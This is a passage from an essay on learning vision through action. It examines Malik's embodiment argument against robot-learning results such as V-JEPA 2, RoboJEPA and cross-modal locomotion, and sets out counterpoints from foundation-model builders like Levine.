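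r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where φ gives the features of a game state s, φ̂ is the forward model's prediction of them and η sets the size of the reward. The agent earns more by going where it cannot yet predict the results of its actions. As the forward model improves, familiar places stop paying and the agent has a reason to move on.

The inverse model makes this reward workable. If the agent had to predict pixels, it would keep getting reward for watching leaves move in the wind, because it could never learn to predict them. Features learned to identify the agent's own actions don't have to represent the leaves, so the leaves bring no reward. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity got through a significant part of the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster. Curiosity is a better way to choose which data to collect than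 random poking, though the experiments took place only in games.

Later researchers also applied curiosity to learning visual features. *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence* (2021) criticises the poking experiment for its random interactions, and trains an agent to seek out images on which its vision model does badly. The vision model then trains on those images, so the agent has to keep finding harder ones.

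### Features from video, actions from robots

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reverses the proportions of the poking experiment. Most of its data is video in which it controls nothing, and only a small amount comes from a robot. The network first learns features from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video from the rest. It then uses the robot data to learn what actions do.

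Because the network predicts its own features, it could collapse the way a forward model can. Assran and colleagues prevent this without an inverse model. They compute the features to be predicted with a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's past weights. Training adjusts the first copy to match the second, but never adjusts the second directly to make the match easier.

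After this stage the team froze the features, so they could no longer collapse, and trained a forward model on top of them. The training data was less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm that people operated by remote control, along with the arm's recorded positions. The data had no labels for the task or for whether it succeeded.

This forward model does choose the robot's actions. Given a goal picture, the program tries out 800 possible actions in the model and compares the predicted features with those of the goal. It refines the best candidates over ten rounds, and the robot then carries out the winner and takes a new picture. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute. The team tested the system on arms in two labs that had contributed nothing to the training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison they used Octo, a controller that learns by imitating demonstrations.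 The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but people supplied part of the plan. For picking up and placing, the robot received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination, as well as the final picture. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

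Inverse models have returned in systems that learn their features and forward model together. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to discourage collapse, as the poking paper did ten years earlier. It also trains the features to reflect the robot's physical configuration and motion, which improved planning on all four of its benchmark tasks compared with the inverse model alone. Training a network to identify the action evidently doesn't make it keep everything that control requires.

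*RoboJEPA*, the successor to V-JEPA 2, uses far more robot data. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions, and trained forward models of up to 8 billion parameters on frozen video features. The models' predictions and the robots' success rates both improved steadily with the computing power used in training. A real Franka arm could grasp, lift and place objects from a single goal picture, but models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. In simulation, only the models with the most training could handle objects in tasks where the robot can't just take whichever action brings it closest to the goal. The poking robot had this problem with obstacles.

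## How the papers relate to Malik's later argument

Since 2020 Malik has argued in interviews, lectures and short articles that AI needs perception and action in the physical world, and that reading text is no substitute. He has made the case piece by piece, on different occasions. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Vision evolved to guide movement. Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023) carries a lecture from March of that year, which he began with the first animals that could move about, some 550 million years ago. Moving helped them find food, but only if they could perceive where to go. He then repeated Gibson's slogan, "We see in order to move and we move in order to see", which opens *Learning to See by Moving* with its halves the other way round.
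2. Touch and movement supply free supervision. In a 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jitendra Malik*, he described a child playing with a ball. The fingers give a sparse impression of its shape and the eyes give a picture. Both come from the same object, so each can check the other, and the child doesn't even need to know the word "ball".
3. Acting helps to separate cause from correlation. Medical researchers find out whether a drug works by giving it to some patients and not to others. Malik said in the same interview that children run small experiments of this kind all the time, and that machines could run them too, on real robots and in simulation.
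4. Language builds on what perception and action have already taught. All human languages have ways of talking about space and time, and Malik argued in 2020 that these notions must have come from seeing and acting, long before anyone spoke. In 2021, Malik, in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, called language models "castles in the air" because they lack this grounding. He added that they were quite useful castles.

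Malik concluded that research which neglects most of these ingredients is unlikely to lead to what he called "wide" AI. This is the embodiment hypothesis, for which he quoted Smith and Gasser, who think that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to human intelligence. Malik's requirement for AI is less strict. He argued that AI need not "slavishly mimic" a baby's development, but that it does need perception, interaction, a grasp of everyday physics and of other minds, and language tied to all of these.

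The premise about evolution can't support much of this by itself. Even if vision evolved to guide movement, a machine might acquire it in some other way. Malik said as much in 2020, when he cited the usual example of aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, and described learning like a child as the approach he would bet on. He also granted that people now use their eyes for purposes far from survival, such as judging a painting. A Brown University post (2026), written in response to someone else's claim that action is the sole purpose of computer vision, adds other uses, such as taking precise measurements in engineering and analysing animal behaviour in cognitive science.

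Malik also made a practical argument, that earlier visual experience reduces the number of examples needed to learn something new. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a 16-year-old can learn to drive in a short course because teenagers are already "visual geniuses". They know what objects look like from other sides and how people tend to move, so they only have to learn steering, braking and how traffic behaves. They can also cope with events no lesson covered, such as junk falling off the truck in front. Computer vision systems in 2020 mostly started from scratch and needed far more examples than people do. Learning to See by Moving had tested a version of Malik's claim about earlier experience in 2015, using small numbers of labelled images.

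### What the two papers can support

Both networks learned something useful from free supervision, without labels. But the features learned from the car's motion hardly helped on PASCAL, and the poking team never tested its features on recognition, so the papers leave open whether this kind of supervision can replace labels. The supervision also took time to collect, as the robot needed more than 400 hours for its pokes. Unlike the child with the ball, neither network had a sense of touch.

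Only Learning to Poke by Poking is relevant to the distinction between cause and correlation, because its robot poked at random, much as a medical trial randomly assigns patients to treatments. The 2016 paper didn't measure whether random poking helped the network learn more about causes. One way to test this would be to train a second network on the same number of skilful pokes and compare how well the two networks predict the result of an unusual poke.

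Neither paper tests anything about language, including whether a language model would improve if it first learned from poking objects. The only words used with the networks were category labels in the later tests of the 2015 features. The step from "a robot can learn from its pokes" to "general intelligence needs a body" rests on the evidence from child development and on Malik's reading of evolution.

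The Gibson slogan and the article by Smith and Gasser are two of the documented links between the papers and Malik's later argument. The 2016 paper cites the article, and Malik recommended it in 2020 and quoted it in 2021. In *Vision for Manipulation and Navigation*, Malik (2017) said that insights from human development guided his group considerably. He also described models for handling objects "acquired by experimentation", which sounds a lot like the poking robot, though he doesn't name it in the abstract.

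However, we can only infer that the two experiments persuaded Malik, or that he counts them as evidence. In the 2021 response, he mentions only one experiment from his group, the object detector of Girshick and colleagues, which learned from ImageNet's labels. He mentions it because he likes the idea of training a big general model and then fine-tuning it.

### A robot that labels its own view of the stairs

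In Malik's later research, the work closest to the 2015 paper is *Learning Visual Locomotion with Cross-Modal Supervision* (Loquercio, Kumar and Malik, 2022). It began with a four-legged robot that had learned to walk in simulation without a camera. The robot could get over some obstacles by feel but could not prepare for a step before reaching it.

Suppose the camera sees a step 15 cm high. A second and a half later one of the robot's legs is standing on it, and the angles of the leg's joints reveal how high the ground is there. The program goes back to the earlier image and attaches this height to it as the right answer. Training therefore brings

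V(Iₜ) close to d(t + 1.5 s),

where Iₜ is the camera image at time t, V is the vision network's prediction and d is the depth under each leg, computed from the joints. Proprioception labels the images, and it does so for as long as the robot keeps walking. In the lecture that Berkeley Talks published, Malik described a robot that was clumsy on the first day, got further up on the second and made it all the way on the third. The vision network needed less than half an hour of real walking.

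The signal suits its purpose better than the car's did, because the height of the next step is exactly what the robot's legs need. But the experiment was about walking, so it can't show that a network can learn to recognise objects from having a body.

Bai, Tran and colleagues (2025), including Malik, went in the other direction in *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction*. Their model takes recent video from a head-mounted camera and a description of the wearer's next movement, and predicts what the camera will see. If the wearer reaches out with the left arm, for example, the arm should appear in the predicted video. This is a forward model like the one in the poking paper, but the action is a list of 48 numbers instead of a poke. Three numbers give the movement of the whole body through space, and the other 45 give the rotations of 15 upper-body joints. The people in the recordings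 controlled the movement, so the model again learns from movement that was not its own, but with a far more detailed record of it than the car provided.

### Simulated ground and other people's pictures

Two other projects from the same years fit the argument less neatly. In one, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), again with Malik, used simulation alone to train a four-legged robot to walk, with a method called *Rapid Motor Adaptation* (RMA). They first trained a walking program that received a summary of how slippery the simulated ground was and how much weight the robot carried. A real robot doesn't have this information, so they trained a second network to estimate the summary from the robot's recent actions and how its body had responded. For example, if a leg slips further than the command should have sent it, the ground is probably slippery.

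The real robot then walked on sand, mud and tall grass without further training, and it got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials. This is sensorimotor learning in the full sense, because the controller learned from the results of its own actions, but all the training took place in simulation. That is consistent with Malik's statement in 2020 that he wanted to use both robots and simulators. It does mean that "acting in the physical world" is too strong a requirement if read literally. The training still depended on the real world, though, because the programmers had to build into the simulator the physics they had learned there.

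*Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training*, by Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, including Malik and Abbeel (2022), is harder to reconcile with the idea that one learns to see by acting. The team hid most of each picture and trained a network to fill in the rest, using pictures from the internet and from cameras that people wore. The largest network learned from 4.5 million images. They then froze the network and trained a small controller on its features to operate a real robot, so the vision network learned without any action by the robot. Reconstruction had produced poor features before 2015, but these features worked better for the robot than features learned from ImageNet labels. People did take many of the pictures, however, and the pictures show hands at work, which may be part of why they helped.

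In his lecture *Robot Learning, with inspiration from child development*, Malik (2024) said that robot learning lacked data on the scale available for language and vision, and called training in simulation a "workhorse" of his group's research. He thought combining vision, touch and proprioception was key for delicate tasks such as twisting off a bottle cap. To get more data, he hoped that robots would learn by imitating people, and his group was working on recovering the three-dimensional movements of bodies and hands from video. That plan is sensible, and babies also learn by watching, but it relies on recordings of someone else's actions. His view of where the important problems lie did not change, and in a June 2026 post he told vision researchers that "the real action is at the sensorimotor level".

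### Two answers from people who build large models

In 2021, Malik responded to a Stanford report that had introduced the term "foundation model". Bommasani and Liang replied to him and other critics that year in *Reflections on Foundation Models*. They define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision, that people can adapt to many tasks. Apart from the broad data, this definition would describe the 2015 network quite well.

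In their reply, they quote Malik's list of ingredients with approval and agree that foundation models should have grounding. But they point out that such models need not be language models, and that some already had a kind of grounding. CLIP had learned from internet images paired with text, MERLOT had learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural network that predicts physical changes. They also deny having claimed that foundation models alone are the foundation of AI.

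Training on images as well as text, as CLIP and MERLOT do, answers the complaint that language models are connected only to text, but not the complaint that they learn without acting. Both models learn from pictures that other people took, as the car's network in Learning to See by Moving did, but they don't have its motion-sensor data. In 2021, the two sides agreed that language needs grounding but disagreed about whether visual data was enough without action.

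Sergey Levine's disagreement is more interesting because he helped write the poking paper. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds VLAs, and explained its approach to Patel in a 2025 podcast interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. The company takes a vision-language model based on Gemma, an open model from Google, and attaches a module that turns the model's internal processing into smooth, rapid movements. Levine compared the added parts to a small visual cortex and a small motor cortex.

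Levine says the main benefit of a pretrained model is prior knowledge. The model can already identify objects and tell roughly where they are. It can also make a reasonable guess about what happens if you walk past a sign warning of a slippery floor, without having experienced a fall. Like Malik in his example of the teenage driver, Levine thinks a machine should know a lot about the world before it learns to control anything. Malik expected that knowledge to come from years of looking at and handling things, while Levine gets most of it from the internet.

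Levine also told Patel that once a robot was good enough, his team could improve it further by standing next to it and telling it what to do, such as to pick up the cup and put it in the sink. Here the robot learns to act from language, the reverse of the order in the title of Jitendra Malik's episode of The Robot Brains Podcast, "Building AI from the ground-up, sensorimotor before language". Smith and Gasser's account allows for this, since it holds that words help children to think.

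Levine still thinks acting is important, though. A model trained to predict everything in a video of a street can learn a lot about the clouds and little about the pedestrians. Levine thinks that having a task helps a robot focus on what matters. Similarly, someone who watches sports for a year before finding out they will have to play tennis has wasted much of that year. For this reason, he expects models that control robots to learn more from ordinary video, but he doesn't think this solves everything. He also has too little robot data, and estimated that the company's dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train multimodal models.

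Internet pretraining has produced good results in robotics. ActiveMimic, the 2026 robot controller that learned from people's head movements, started as a vision-language model, and Physical Intelligence's π₀ did nearly as well at restocking a shelf. Large companies are following the same route. Rogers (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain that can jump between robot bodies* that Google is putting its Gemini model inside humanoid robots. But ActiveMimic owed part of its success to the head movements, so it is evidence for both internet pretraining and egomotion.

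### "Narrow" settings, five years on

Malik wrote in 2021 that language models had so far shown their power only in "narrow" settings, which is no longer true. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). The month before, OpenAI had released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). Mathematics may be narrow, but the same general models also write software and answer questions about almost anything. Many of them now take in images as well as text, but none of them first learned by handling objects.

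Malik offered an explanation for part of this in 2020, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people underestimate vision because they do it unconsciously, whereas they notice the effort of proving a theorem or playing chess. If what feels hard to people is often easy for machines, we should expect machines to prove theorems before they can do housework. But he also predicted that language would be "the hardest nut to crack", harder than vision or handling objects, and that prediction failed. It would have been natural to expect this if language had to be built on sensorimotor skill.

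The text itself may be the reason, since writing, as Levine remarked to Patel, has already reduced the world to the parts that people care about. People with bodies wrote that text, so a model trained on it may pick up much of what they learned through their bodies. Malik could therefore be right that human language depends on sensorimotor experience, even if some machines can use language without it.

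Malik said in 2020 that human-level AI was possible in principle but would not arrive within 20 years, though he called that timeline a wild guess. He also said that fears of it arriving in 10 or 20 years were "unwarranted". He based both views on the pace of progress and on how much about language and thought was still unknown. He wanted people to worry about harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions and self-driving cars that kill pedestrians.

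Models are still weak at vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text.

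That is what we would expect if Malik is right, but there are other possible explanations. The models may have seen too few pictures of the right kind, or their vision components may lose fine detail before the rest of the model can use it. The team also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the mix of errors partly depends on which questions they started with. Most importantly, the exam doesn't compare models that learned by acting with otherwise identical models that did not. To test whether a body helps, someone would have to train two copies of a model on equal amounts of video, let only one control the camera and what happens in front of it, and give both the same visual questions.
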